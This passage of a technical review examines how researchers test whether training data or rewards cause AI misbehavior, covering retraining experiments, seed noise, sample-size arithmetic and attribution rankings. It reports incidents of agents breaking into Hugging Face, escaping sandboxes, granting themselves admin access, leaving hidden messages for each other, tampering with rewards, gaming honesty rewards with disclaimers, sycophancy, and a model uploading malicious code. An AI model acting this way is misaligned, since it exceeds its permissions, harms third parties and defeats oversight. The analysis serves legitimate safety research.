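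This could happen even if each change looked safe on its own. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer 0.6 points less than a candid one. A new reward for user approval gives the flattering answer 0.5 points more, and another change gives it 0.2 points more. The candid answer still wins by 0.1 points with only the first addition and by 0.4 with only the second, but the flattering answer wins by 0.1 with both. OpenAI says that it often tests adjustments independently before combining them, and both of these changes would have passed such tests. Removing either one from the combined update would have restored the preference for candor.

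As an immediate fix, OpenAI changed the system prompt a day before it began the full rollback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also announced plans to refine training and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. Like other training against the behavior, these measures would not test the diagnosis of what caused it.

#### The goblins

OpenAI compared outputs from the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the "Nerdy" personality reward tended to give higher scores to outputs with those words. This is more informative than the concentration of goblin mentions among users of that personality, because it shows that the reward favored the habit. The comparison does not measure how much of the habit came from the reward.

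OpenAI tracked how often goblins were mentioned with and without the "Nerdy" prompt during training, to explain why they also appeared without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, which suggests that the habit had spread from responses with the prompt to those without it. Another influence on both conditions could have produced the same pattern.

OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. Developers sometimes reuse a model's RL outputs as SFT examples, so a habit rewarded in one model can pass to the next through its fine-tuning data. Setting the reward's weight to zero might change little, because the SFT data would still teach the habit. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, which is a sensible fix but doesn't show how much each change contributed. Four training runs, covering every combination of the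 two changes, would measure their separate effects.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods, and messages between agents that drew them away from their goal. It also identifies habits that training had rewarded.

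One agent was asked in training to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward. Another gave itself administrator access to change the time on a social media post because its interface offered no way to do so. Some agents had also learned to leave messages for each other in shared infrastructure. OpenAI reviewed its models' reasoning during training and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing had increased over runs that contributed to the model behind the attack. Unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms rose sharply.

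These examples establish that training rewarded the kind of behavior seen in the attack. The trends are harder to interpret, because a model that becomes more capable also gets better at finding loopholes. Cheating could therefore rise even if the rewards for earlier cheating had little effect on later behavior. Retraining with the loopholes closed would help separate the effect of those rewards from the effect of greater capability, but the report describes no such run.

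Some suspected causes can be tested without retraining the model. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from that group. An experimenter could remove those tasks and rerun the same model in a secure simulation. OpenAI tested a different change in how the model is used, and found that its production software and system prompt could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This suppresses the behavior without changing whatever the model learned in training.

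According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. Their review was therefore not designed to settle whether training caused the agents' behavior.

#### Anthropic's hackable environments

Anthropic came closer to a controlled test after its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It suspected that flawed training environments had contributed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the model before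 this training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree.

This add-back test is good evidence that heavy training on hackable environments is enough to cause serious misbehavior. Anthropic later reported that, in a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, an Opus variant trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, while eight other Claude models never did. Those eight models had also gone through RL, so going through RL is unlikely to be enough by itself to cause the attack.

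A tighter control would have trained on the same 80 environments after repairing them. Comparing the model only with its earlier version doesn't show whether the loopholes or something else about those tasks caused the change. A model trained only on hackable environments may also behave very differently from one trained mostly on sound environments with an occasional hackable one. Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training was the sole cause of its incidents.

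The rollback of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 was more like a removal test. During RL, the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, apparently because other environments did have one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training. However, the published account gives no behavior rates for the new run and describes no second run with the old environments, which would show whether the habits would have returned without those changes.

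In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged over 10% of them for problems, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairing them. Later models may have benefited, but the repairs changed too much at once to identify which environments mattered.

#### Biased reasoning in Claude Mythos 5

In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while insisting that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic looked for a cause of this biased reasoning in the model's training but did not find a definitive one.

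It did find milder forms. A classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in RL and 2.0% near the end, and Anthropic concluded that training was not obviously encouraging the habit. The falling rate is some evidence for this, although rewards could also have slowed the decline. A more specific suspected cause was a set of computer-use tasks where a flaw made the intended solution unavailable. Mythos 5 sometimes guessed passwords or invented data in these tasks, and justified this on the grounds that the website was a simulation, which was true in training. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the environments, but it does not report retraining Mythos 5 without them.

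Anthropic also compared two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on early versions of environments that reward a model for respecting boundaries, for example by giving up when a legitimate obstacle makes a task impossible. The released version was trained without these environments but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions, so the environments were not the only difference between the two. The released version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier runs.

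A later comparison used two models trained from the same checkpoint partway through RL. One was the released Mythos 5, and the other continued training with a broader set of these alignment environments. On a 1-to-10 scale, where higher means more biased reasoning, the shared checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1, and the model with the broader set 2.8. The comparison used 12 seeds, but these appear to be starting points for an automated auditor, not repeated training runs, so each average probably comes from one trained model.

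Anthropic now considers leaving those environments out a mistake, and the comparison supports that view. But their omission cannot have created the biased reasoning. The score was already higher at the shared checkpoint than at the end of either branch, so the model must have acquired the habit before the branches split.

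## How many retrained models are needed to tell a real drop from chance?

A removal test needs only a few models per arm if the drop is several times larger than the usual difference between models trained on the same data. If the drop is about the same size as that difference, the test needs around 16 per arm. Some experimenters train just one model per arm, as Golechha and colleagues did for each of their inoculation prompts, and can detect only very large effects.

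### Three sources of variation

Repeating an arm with a new seed gives a different model. In pretraining, the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same checkpoint, so the seed affects only the order of the data and, with LoRA, the starting values of the added matrices.

The measured rate of misbehavior also varies with the choice of prompts and from one sample of responses to the next. The effect of the prompts is partly predictable, since Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activations on the evaluation prompts, recorded before narrow fine-tuning, could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. Every arm should therefore answer the same prompts.

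The judge model also adds variation, since it may score the same response differently each time. The measured rate also depends on which scores count as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tested cut-offs from 50 to 90 on three tasks and four models. The rates changed with the cut-off, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same. A comparison between arms can therefore be valid even if the cut-off is arbitrary, as long as every arm uses the same one.

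Suppose an arm has *n* models. Let σ_seed be the standard deviation of their true behavior rates, and σ_eval the standard deviation of the error in measuring one model. If the measurement errors are independent between models, the variance of the arm's average rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{r}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2}{n}$$

Sampling more responses from each model reduces σ_eval but leaves σ_seed unchanged. If σ_seed is 4 percentage points and σ_eval is 1 point, an average based on one model has a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Unlimited responses from that model would reduce this only to 4.0, while training a second model would reduce it to 2.9.

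Errors in the models' measured misbehavior rates are not fully independent when every model answers the same prompts and the same judge scores every answer. If the prompts are unusually provocative, every model's rate will be too high, and training more models won't correct it. Subtracting one arm's rate from the other's removes most of this shared error if it affects both arms about equally.

### The noise in the OLMo 2 results

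The random-removal controls in the OLMo 2 experiment give a rough estimate of training noise. Xiao and Aranguri found that the baseline model gave harmful responses 7.63% of the time. The rate was 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67% after they deleted 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs, respectively. If deleting random pairs has no real effect, these four models are repeats of the same condition. Their mean rate is 7.3%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

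The published margins of error are smaller than this spread would suggest. They come from resampling prompts, so they leave out training noise. The harmfulness score is 8.18 ± 0.49 after deleting 12,000 random pairs and 6.67 ± 0.45 after deleting 30,000. Although these ranges don't overlap, the difference is more likely to come from training noise than from the number of pairs deleted.

More responses would hardly have helped. Each rate already comes from 12,000 responses, and at a rate of 7.3% the random variation in that many responses has a standard deviation of at most

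$$\sqrt{\frac{0.073 \times 0.927}{12{,}000}} \approx 0.0024$$

or 0.24 points. This accounts for only about a tenth of the variance between the four models. With four times as many responses, the standard deviation between models would fall from 0.72 to about 0.69 points.

The drop after targeted deletion is much larger than the noise. Deleting the 30,000 pairs closest to the activation direction gave a rate of 2.86%, about 4.5 points below the mean of the four models, or six times their standard deviation. Four models give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Allowing for that, a new model with unchanged behavior would have a rate between about 4.8% and 9.9% in 95% of cases. Seven of the nine targeted deletions gave rates below this range. The two exceptions, the smallest deletion by activation direction (5.13%) and the largest by gradient similarity (5.78%), would be weak evidence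 on their own.

The differences between ranking methods are much less certain. The chance difference between two models from the same arm has a standard deviation of about 1 point (0.72 × √2). When Xiao and Aranguri deleted 3,000 pairs, the toxicity ranking did 0.27 points better than gradient similarity. When they deleted 12,000, gradient similarity did 0.20 points better than the activation direction. Neither gap is evidence that one method is better.

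Even the largest gap, 2.92 points between the activation direction and gradient similarity at 30,000 pairs, is slightly below the 3.2 points needed to distinguish a gap from noise by this rough estimate. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradient similarity gets worse as more pairs are deleted, but the drop they are explaining could therefore be the result of a single unlucky run.

This arithmetic assumes that the three random deletions did not change the true rate. The largest one removed 8% of the data and so shortened training, which might have changed the rate slightly. In that case the real training noise is below 0.7 points. The noise could also be larger, especially if all four runs shared a seed, since they would then vary less than independent runs. The calculation also assumes that every arm is equally noisy, but models that rarely misbehave may vary less because their rates can't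 fall below zero.

### A rule for the number of runs

To plan an experiment, researchers usually choose a false-alarm rate, often 5%, and a power (the chance of detecting a real effect), often 80%. Let σ be the standard deviation between models in one arm, including evaluation error, and δ the drop the experimenter wants to detect. With *n* models in each of two arms, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/*n*).

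At the 5% level, the measured difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the true drop has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it, or 2.80 in total. Solving for *n* gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2 \, \sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7 \, \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the standard deviation is 4 points, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 10 models per arm, and detecting a drop half as large takes about 40. These numbers apply when the experimenter already knows the standard deviation. Estimating it from the same few models makes the test less sensitive, so adding one or two models per arm is sensible.

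Some behaviors vary much more from run to run than others. In the two 7B Olmo runs by Golechha and colleagues that differed only in their seed, the average misalignment rates were 12.8% and 10.0%, which gives an estimated standard deviation of about 2 points. The rates of framing a colleague were 65% and 39%, which gives a standard deviation of about 18 points. Estimates from two models could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but they are still useful for planning.

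| Behavior | Standard deviation between models | Drop to detect | Models per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, harmful compliance | 0.7 points | 0.3 points | About 90 |
| OLMo 2, harmful compliance | 0.7 points | 0.75 points | About 14 |
| Olmo 7B, average misalignment | 2 points | 5 points | About 3 |
| Olmo 7B, framing a colleague | 18 points | 20 points | About 13 |

The 0.75-point difference in the second row is the gap between deletion by activation direction and deletion by toxicity score at 30,000 pairs. It would therefore take about 14 full DPO runs per ranking to tell which is better, though one run of each is enough to suggest that both work.

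Averaging several evaluations can make a test more sensitive, because the noise in one partly cancels the noise in another. But an average can hide the effect of a suspected cause that changes only one kind of misbehavior, such as framing. An experimenter interested in framing should measure it separately and plan to train more models, because that test may be less sensitive.

Three seeds per arm is a common compromise, and *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* uses three unless it states otherwise. By the rule above, three models per arm can reliably detect a drop only if it is at least 2.3 times the standard deviation between models, and in practice the drop should be larger still. Three models are enough for many experiments on emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning can raise a rate from nearly zero to 20% or more, but often too few when the suspected cause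 accounts for only part of a behavior.

Testing many suspects creates more chances for a false alarm. If an experimenter tests 20 suspects that have no effect, on average one will still appear significant at the 5% level. Since every removal arm is compared with the same baseline, training extra baseline models makes all the comparisons more precise.

### Sharing seeds between arms

An experimenter can often manage with fewer models by using the same seeds in both arms. Some seeds lead to a high behavior rate whether or not the suspect is present. If each model trained without the suspect is paired with the model that had the same seed and the full data, subtracting one rate from the other removes this shared variation. If ρ is the correlation between the rates of paired models, the number of pairs needed is

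$$n \approx 15.7 \, \frac{\sigma^2 (1 - \rho)}{\delta^2}$$

Pairing cuts the number of models needed in the example from 10 per arm to five if the correlation is 0.5, but doesn't reduce it if the correlation is zero. The experimenter won't know the correlation in advance, but a few pilot pairs can give a rough estimate.

Using the same seed in both arms doesn't guarantee a good match. A program that shuffles 10,000 examples with seed 7 will generally produce a completely different order when it shuffles only 9,000 of them with the same seed, so the two models see the remaining examples in unrelated batches. Shuffling the full list first and then skipping the deleted examples is better.

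Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, matched their runs even more closely when they deleted single examples. Each pair of runs had the same starting weights, data order and batches of eight. They left the deleted example's batch with seven examples instead of moving another one up, so the other batches stayed the same. They also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and used software settings that make calculations repeatable.

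This is practical only for small deletions. Removing 10% of a dataset either leaves gaps in most batches or shifts the remaining examples into different batches. Small differences between two runs can also grow as training continues, which weakens the correlation. In reinforcement learning, the runs no longer match once the two models start to write different attempts.

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) deleted single training images and retrained small image classification networks. They either used ten sets of starting weights or kept one set and varied only the order of the data. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they calculated a p-value, the chance of seeing at least as large a difference if the deletion had no effect.

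On a small set of handwritten digits, fixing the starting weights lowered the average p-value from 0.331 to 0.025, so the effects of many deletions became detectable. On a small set of color photographs, it lowered the average only from 0.692 to 0.487, and the average would be about 0.5 if deletion had no effect. Controlling this one source of randomness was therefore not enough for the photographs.

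### Why deleting one example rarely works

A single example usually changes a behavior rate by far less than training noise does. Deleting 30,000 pairs from OLMo 2's preference data lowered the rate by 4.77 points. If each pair contributed equally, deleting one would lower it by about 0.00016 points. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points between models, detecting that drop would take more than 300 million models per arm.

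Removal tests delete large groups of examples because a larger drop takes far fewer retrained models to detect. If examples contribute equally and their effects add up, deleting ten times as many makes the drop ten times as large, and detecting it takes only a hundredth as many models. In practice, some examples surely matter much more than the average.

Researchers long treated leave-one-out retraining as the ground truth for judging attribution methods. To avoid retraining from scratch, some took a finished model and trained it a little further without the example. Bae and colleagues explain that this may measure the effect of the extra training rather than that of the missing example. Averaging full retraining runs over many random seeds is better, but can still be unreliable.

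Nguyen and colleagues found that the noise from retraining was often larger than the effect of deleting an image. Pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect were rare, and they advised researchers to trust attribution only in such cases. In Bae and colleagues' 2024 comparison of attribution methods, every method's predictions agreed much less well with retraining when only one example was removed than when a larger share of the data was.

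Li and colleagues used 2,550 training runs to measure the small effects of removing single passages from the training data. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on just 1,024 passages. They chose 50 of these passages at random before calculating any attribution scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of the chosen passages.

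They then measured how each deletion changed the model's error on 487 other passages and averaged the changes over the 50 seeds. Averaging reduces the noise about sevenfold, since √50 is about 7. They compared the measured effects with the predictions of two attribution methods. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the predicted and measured orders matched exactly, was 0.397 for their method, LoRIF, and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also works with compressed gradients.

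These correlations are good evidence that the averaged effects were not pure noise, because noise would not correlate with predictions made from gradients. They do not show how many of the 50 passages individually had an effect distinguishable from noise. The published confidence intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 for LoRIF and 0.353 to 0.377 for LoGRA, come from resampling the 487 test passages. Like the margins in the OLMo 2 experiment, they do not measure how the result would change with different seeds or a different set of 50 passages to delete.

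The conditions also made an effect unusually easy to detect. There were only 1,024 passages, so each was a much larger share of the training data than one example in a dataset of several hundred thousand. Error on a passage is a smoother measure than a behavior rate, because it can change when the model's predictions shift slightly, even if its responses stay the same.

Meeus and colleagues measured the effects of single examples with a design from earlier research that takes less compute. Each record was in the training data of about half of their 1,000 models, so they could use the same models to measure how each record affected the model's error on that record and on all the others. But the rest of the training data also differs between the models, which adds noise. A record tended to affect the model's error on that same record more than its error on other records, which makes that effect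 easier to detect.

Groups of passages are much easier to test. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used all 232,585 passages in their dataset and trained models with only three shared seeds. They measured how deletions changed perplexity on 10 test passages. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. Deleting the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked as most helpful for a test passage raised its perplexity by 0.87 on average, while deleting the 128 ranked lowest reduced it by 0.07. Both deletions shortened training by the same amount, so that can't explain the difference.

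### Effects that an average can hide

Comparing averages can miss a suspected cause that changes how much misbehavior varies between models. Suppose ten models trained with the suspected cause each misbehave 10% of the time, while of ten trained without it, nine never misbehave and one always does. Both groups average 10%, but the difference matters a lot to a developer who releases only one model.

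In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that attribution should account for randomness in training. They treat a dataset as determining a distribution of possible models, from which each training run draws one at random. The influence of an example is then the change in that distribution when the example is removed. Researchers can measure the change in the average, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the results in one distribution would have to move to match the other.

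Which example matters most can depend on the measure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a network on a simple curve-fitting task and found that deleting one data point changed the average prediction the most. Deleting a different point changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They also used their method to find handwritten digits whose deletion should change the variance a lot but the average very little, and retraining confirmed this.

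For a removal test, this is a reason to report every model's rate instead of only the average. It also affects the number of models needed. If the standard deviations of the two arms are σ₁ and σ₂, the rule becomes

$$n \approx 7.85 \, \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{\delta^2}$$

An experimenter who estimates the noise only from the baseline arm may therefore train too few models.

Reinforcement learning is especially likely to produce a few extreme runs, because a model either discovers a hack or doesn't. With only two outcomes, the variance within an arm is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of discovery. By the rule above, distinguishing an arm with an 86% chance from one with a 63% chance, as in the earlier example, would take about 50 training runs per arm.

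## How often do attribution rankings survive retraining?

Attribution rankings have passed retraining tests in several experiments where researchers supplied data they knew was bad. Results on ordinary fine-tuning data are mixed. None of the main studies gives an overall survival rate, and any rate would depend on how survival is defined, because a ranking can put the right examples at the top and still be wrong about most of the others.

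### Three standards of survival

The easiest standard to meet is the random-removal control, which requires that deleting the highest-ranked examples change the behavior more than deleting the same amount at random. This tests only the top of the ranking, so a method that put the 500 worst examples first and shuffled the other 99,500 would pass.

Some researchers compare deleting the highest-ranked examples with deleting the lowest-ranked ones. This also keeps the amount of deleted data equal, and the gap between the two retrained models is usually wider and so easier to detect. But a wide gap can come entirely from deleting the lowest-ranked examples, in which case the highest-ranked ones are no more likely than any others to have caused the misbehavior.

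In a stricter test, the experimenter sorts the data by score, cuts it into equal groups, and trains a separate model on each group. The ranking passes if the behavior rate falls with each step from the highest-scoring group to the lowest. This shows whether the scores predict the behavior rate in the middle of the ranking, where most of the data is.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between an attribution method's predictions and the measured outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data. A method does well if its attribution scores, taken together, predict the effect of removing a large, arbitrary part of the data.

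### How the linear datamodeling score works

Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe the calculation and the errors that creep into it. It has five steps:

1. Draw *M* random subsets of the training data. In their experiments each subset holds half of the data.
2. Train *R* models on each subset, all with different seeds.
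3. Choose a test question and record a number from every model, such as its error on that question. Average the number over the *R* models that share a subset.
4. Predict the same number from the attribution scores, typically by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
5. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measurement, and calculate the correlation between the two orders. Repeat for every test question and average the results.

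If *d_m* is the difference between the two ranks of subset *m*, and there are no ties, the correlation for one question is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_m d_m^2}{M(M^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose a method predicts ranks of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for five subsets, and their measured ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four of the ranks differ by 1 and the other matches, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and random guessing gives about 0.

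The LDS works better for smooth measures, such as a model's error, than for a behavior with redundant causes. In the bad-advice experiments by Paulo and colleagues, training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on all of it. Models trained on random halves of that data would therefore have nearly the same misalignment rate. The measured differences would be mostly training noise, so even an excellent ranking would get a low LDS.

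### Training noise lowers the score

Training noise lowers the LDS in every experiment, and the size of the effect is predictable. The noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it does not change how the predictions and the measured outputs vary together. But it does make the outputs more spread out, and a correlation is smaller when one of its two quantities has extra, unrelated variation. Let λ be the noise ratio, which is the variance that comes from seeds divided by the variance that comes from differences between subsets. With *R* seeds per subset,

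$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

Training on more subsets makes the measured score more precise but leaves it just as far below the true one.

Vary and colleagues estimated the noise ratio in three experiments. The first trained a small image network, ResNet-9, from scratch on the photographs in CIFAR-10. The second fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether a sentence answers a question. The third fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text. Putting their ratios into the formula gives the highest score that a perfect predictor could get on average.

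| Experiment | Noise ratio | Perfect predictor, one seed per subset | Perfect predictor, five seeds per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT on question-and-sentence pairs | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The formula applies to ordinary correlation, but the LDS uses rank correlation. Converting lowers the two figures for photographs slightly, to about 0.46 and 0.75. The noise is probably lower for BERT and GPT-2 because every run started from the same pretrained weights, while each image network started from different random weights.

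Raw scores from different experiments are therefore hard to compare. With one seed per subset, a measured correlation of 0.40 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.84 for the photographs but only 0.47 for GPT-2. It is safer to compare methods tested on the same retrained models, because the noise then shrinks all their correlations by the same factor.

For GPT-2, averaging EK-FAC scores from ten models gave an LDS of 0.464 with five seeds per subset. Correcting for noise would raise this only to about 0.48, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 comes from errors in EK-FAC's predictions. A correlation of that size accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between subsets, so the scores are useful for groups of examples but could often be wrong about a single example. Noise could matter more for LoRIF's correlation with the effects of single deletions, because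 those effects are so small.

Vary and colleagues also found a way to remove the noise from the score. They train at least two models per subset to estimate the variance between seeds, then subtract it from the variance of the averaged outputs before calculating the correlation. On the photographs, this correction with two seeds greatly reduced an error that averaging 20 seeds had not eliminated. To compare results with older papers, researchers can also use the correction to reconstruct the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs.

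A second correction adjusts for the number of subsets, because rank correlation tends to come out too low when there are few. If the true score is 0.46, for example, ten subsets would give about 0.42 on average. With the correction, 32 subsets of the photographs gave as accurate a score as 96 did without it.

The attribution scores are also noisy because they depend on which trained model the researchers analyze. Averaging scores from several models reduces this noise. The researchers could usually use two models from a large group to predict how well the whole group would do, to within 0.008 of the measured score.

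Even with these savings, the LDS is practical mainly for small models. The full GPT-2 experiment used 400 subsets with 20 seeds each, or 8,000 fine-tuning runs. Most tests on larger models therefore use deletion or ordered groups.

### Ranking examples of bad advice

Paulo and colleagues ran one of the most careful deletion tests of an attribution ranking in their work on bad career advice and OLMo 3 7B. To build the ranking, they sampled ten answers to each evaluation question from the misaligned model and had a judge model score them. They then calculated a gradient in which answers scoring above and below the average for their question counted in opposite directions. This cancels out features that all the answers share, such as being in English or offering advice. They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training example had pushed the model in the misaligned direction.

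They trained 12 models for each condition:

| Training data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| All the bad advice | About 45% |
| Without a random fifth | About 45% |
| Without the most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Without the least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

The ranking beat random deletion at both ends. The 5-point drop is small, but a comparison with 12 models per arm should reliably detect it if the standard deviation between models is below about 4.4 points. Deleting the most influential fifth would still be a poor fix because it left nearly nine-tenths of the misalignment.

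The researchers had used the evaluation questions to help build the ranking, which could have given it an unfair advantage. They therefore built another ranking from only half of the questions and tested the retrained models on all of them. The results hardly changed.

The researchers also tested whether the scores were meaningful across the whole ranking, since the deletion results could have come from a few very harmful examples and a few that counteracted them, with a large middle group that were all alike. They sorted the data by score into ten equal groups and trained models on each group alone. The misalignment rate was about 20 points higher for the most influential tenth than for a random tenth, and about 20 points lower for the least influential tenth. The rate declined across the whole range, though not at every step, which makes a uniform middle group unlikely.

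The most and least influential examples look different, though all of them are bad advice. One of the most influential tells someone hoping to work in software to learn outdated languages or get a certificate in typewriting. Another advises a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

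A judge model tended to rate influential examples as more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but these qualities only partly explained the ranking. Choosing training data by the judge's scores changed the misalignment rate less than choosing it by influence. An example's length and the model's error on it had little or no predictive value. The ranking passed two standards even though the researchers could not fully explain what made the top examples so influential.

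### Agreement between seeds and between models

Rankings computed from two trained models might not match. When Paulo and colleagues trained the same model with different seeds, the resulting influence scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. If the differences are independent noise, one run's scores would correlate at about 0.87 to 0.92 with the average over many runs. One seed is therefore enough for a rough ranking, though averaging over a few would help when the exact cut-off matters.

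Rankings from different models were much less correlated. On bad advice about cars, most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative.

These correlations cannot show which ranking is right for a given model, so the researchers retrained models to test whether a ranking computed on one model works for another. They deleted examples from OLMo's training data according to scores computed on Qwen and Llama models. These borrowed rankings still worked to some extent, but the difference in effect between deleting the most and the least influential examples was generally smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Tests on Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Rankings borrowed from the same model family were not reliably better, and sometimes the best borrowed ranking came from a different family.

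A developer diagnosing one model should therefore compute the ranking on that model if possible. A ranking from a smaller or older model may identify some of the right data, but if the misbehavior persists after that data is removed, the result is harder to interpret because the ranking might have missed other examples that contributed to it.

### Why the better detector can be the worse filter

A method can be better at separating bad examples from good ones without being better at changing the model. Paulo and colleagues showed this by mixing equal amounts of good and bad advice and comparing EK-FAC with WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful requests and responses.

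Given a random example of bad advice and a random example of good advice, WildGuard would score the bad one higher 99.98% of the time, and EK-FAC would do so 91.71% of the time. Yet deleting the top fifth of EK-FAC's ranking led to slightly less misalignment than deleting the top fifth of WildGuard's, though the paper also describes the two as changing the misalignment rate equally well.

The size of the deletion helps explain this. Half of the data was bad and the researchers deleted only a fifth of it, so neither method had to find every bad example. All of WildGuard's choices were bad advice, as were about 96% of EK-FAC's. Because the methods were almost equally accurate, the result depended on which bad examples each one chose. EK-FAC ranks examples by their estimated effect on the model, while WildGuard ranks them by how harmful they look.

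In the OLMo 3 control by Rosser and Lee, a judge model did far better than EK-FAC. Half of the dataset was also bad in that test, but the researchers deleted half of the data, enough to remove every bad example. The judge found nearly all of the bad examples, while EK-FAC missed more than a quarter. A small amount of bad advice can sustain emergent misalignment, so the misalignment may persist when that many remain, even if the deleted examples were more influential on average.

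Accuracy at spotting bad examples therefore matters most when a developer can delete all of them. Influence estimates are more useful when the developer can delete only some, or when all the data is bad and a classifier has little to separate. On the dataset made up only of bad advice, deleting the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. This explanation fits both experiments but remains untested, because they also differed in their data, detectors and number of models trained. An experiment that varied only the share of data deleted would test it.

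### Ranking by a concept

Influence functions usually start from particular outputs, which can lead them to training examples that merely share words with those outputs. *Concept Influence* gives an example in which a fine-tuned model recommended violent revenge while mentioning identity checks and privacy laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about such things as legal terms and tax relief. The paper's method starts instead from a direction *v* in the model's internal activations that represents a concept, such as being "evil". It estimates how much each training example *z* strengthened that concept's activation on a test input *x*:

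$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here *f_v(x)* is the strength of the concept in the model's activations, *L(z)* is the model's error on the training example, and *H* is the curvature of the training objective.

The scores take much less compute without the curvature and most of the gradient calculation. The vector filter, which takes the least, measures how strongly an example's own activations point along *v*. Projection difference first subtracts the activations for the response the model would have given without fine-tuning, so it favors examples that would teach the model something new over those that match what it already does.

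The researchers compared these low-compute scores with their concept method and ordinary influence functions in retraining experiments on four emergent-misalignment datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless. The concept method did best. Training on the whole insecure-code dataset produced a model with an evil score of only about 1 out of 100, but training on a small subset chosen by influence produced a score roughly ten times higher.

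The scores that take little compute worked well when the bad data resembled the evaluation, as with medical advice and political opinions. They were less reliable on school mathematics problems with wrong answers, where the vector filter sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. Wrong answers to math problems don't look malicious, so a method that compares only activations may have little information to identify them. Methods that use gradients estimate how training on an example would change the weights, which could explain why they were more reliable.

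Two rankings can disagree on most examples and still both pass a deletion test. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between concept influence and ordinary influence functions was only 0.37 to 0.45, yet deleting the top-ranked examples from either method made the models less evil. A successful deletion is therefore weak evidence that the top-ranked examples are the specific ones responsible, especially when the data contains many bad examples.

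*Concept Influence* also reports a test on real data from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil score of 0.8. This is a good practical result, but the ranking may not explain all of it, because training on a random 5% might also have kept the model closer to its original evil score.

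### Influential examples that do nothing when deleted

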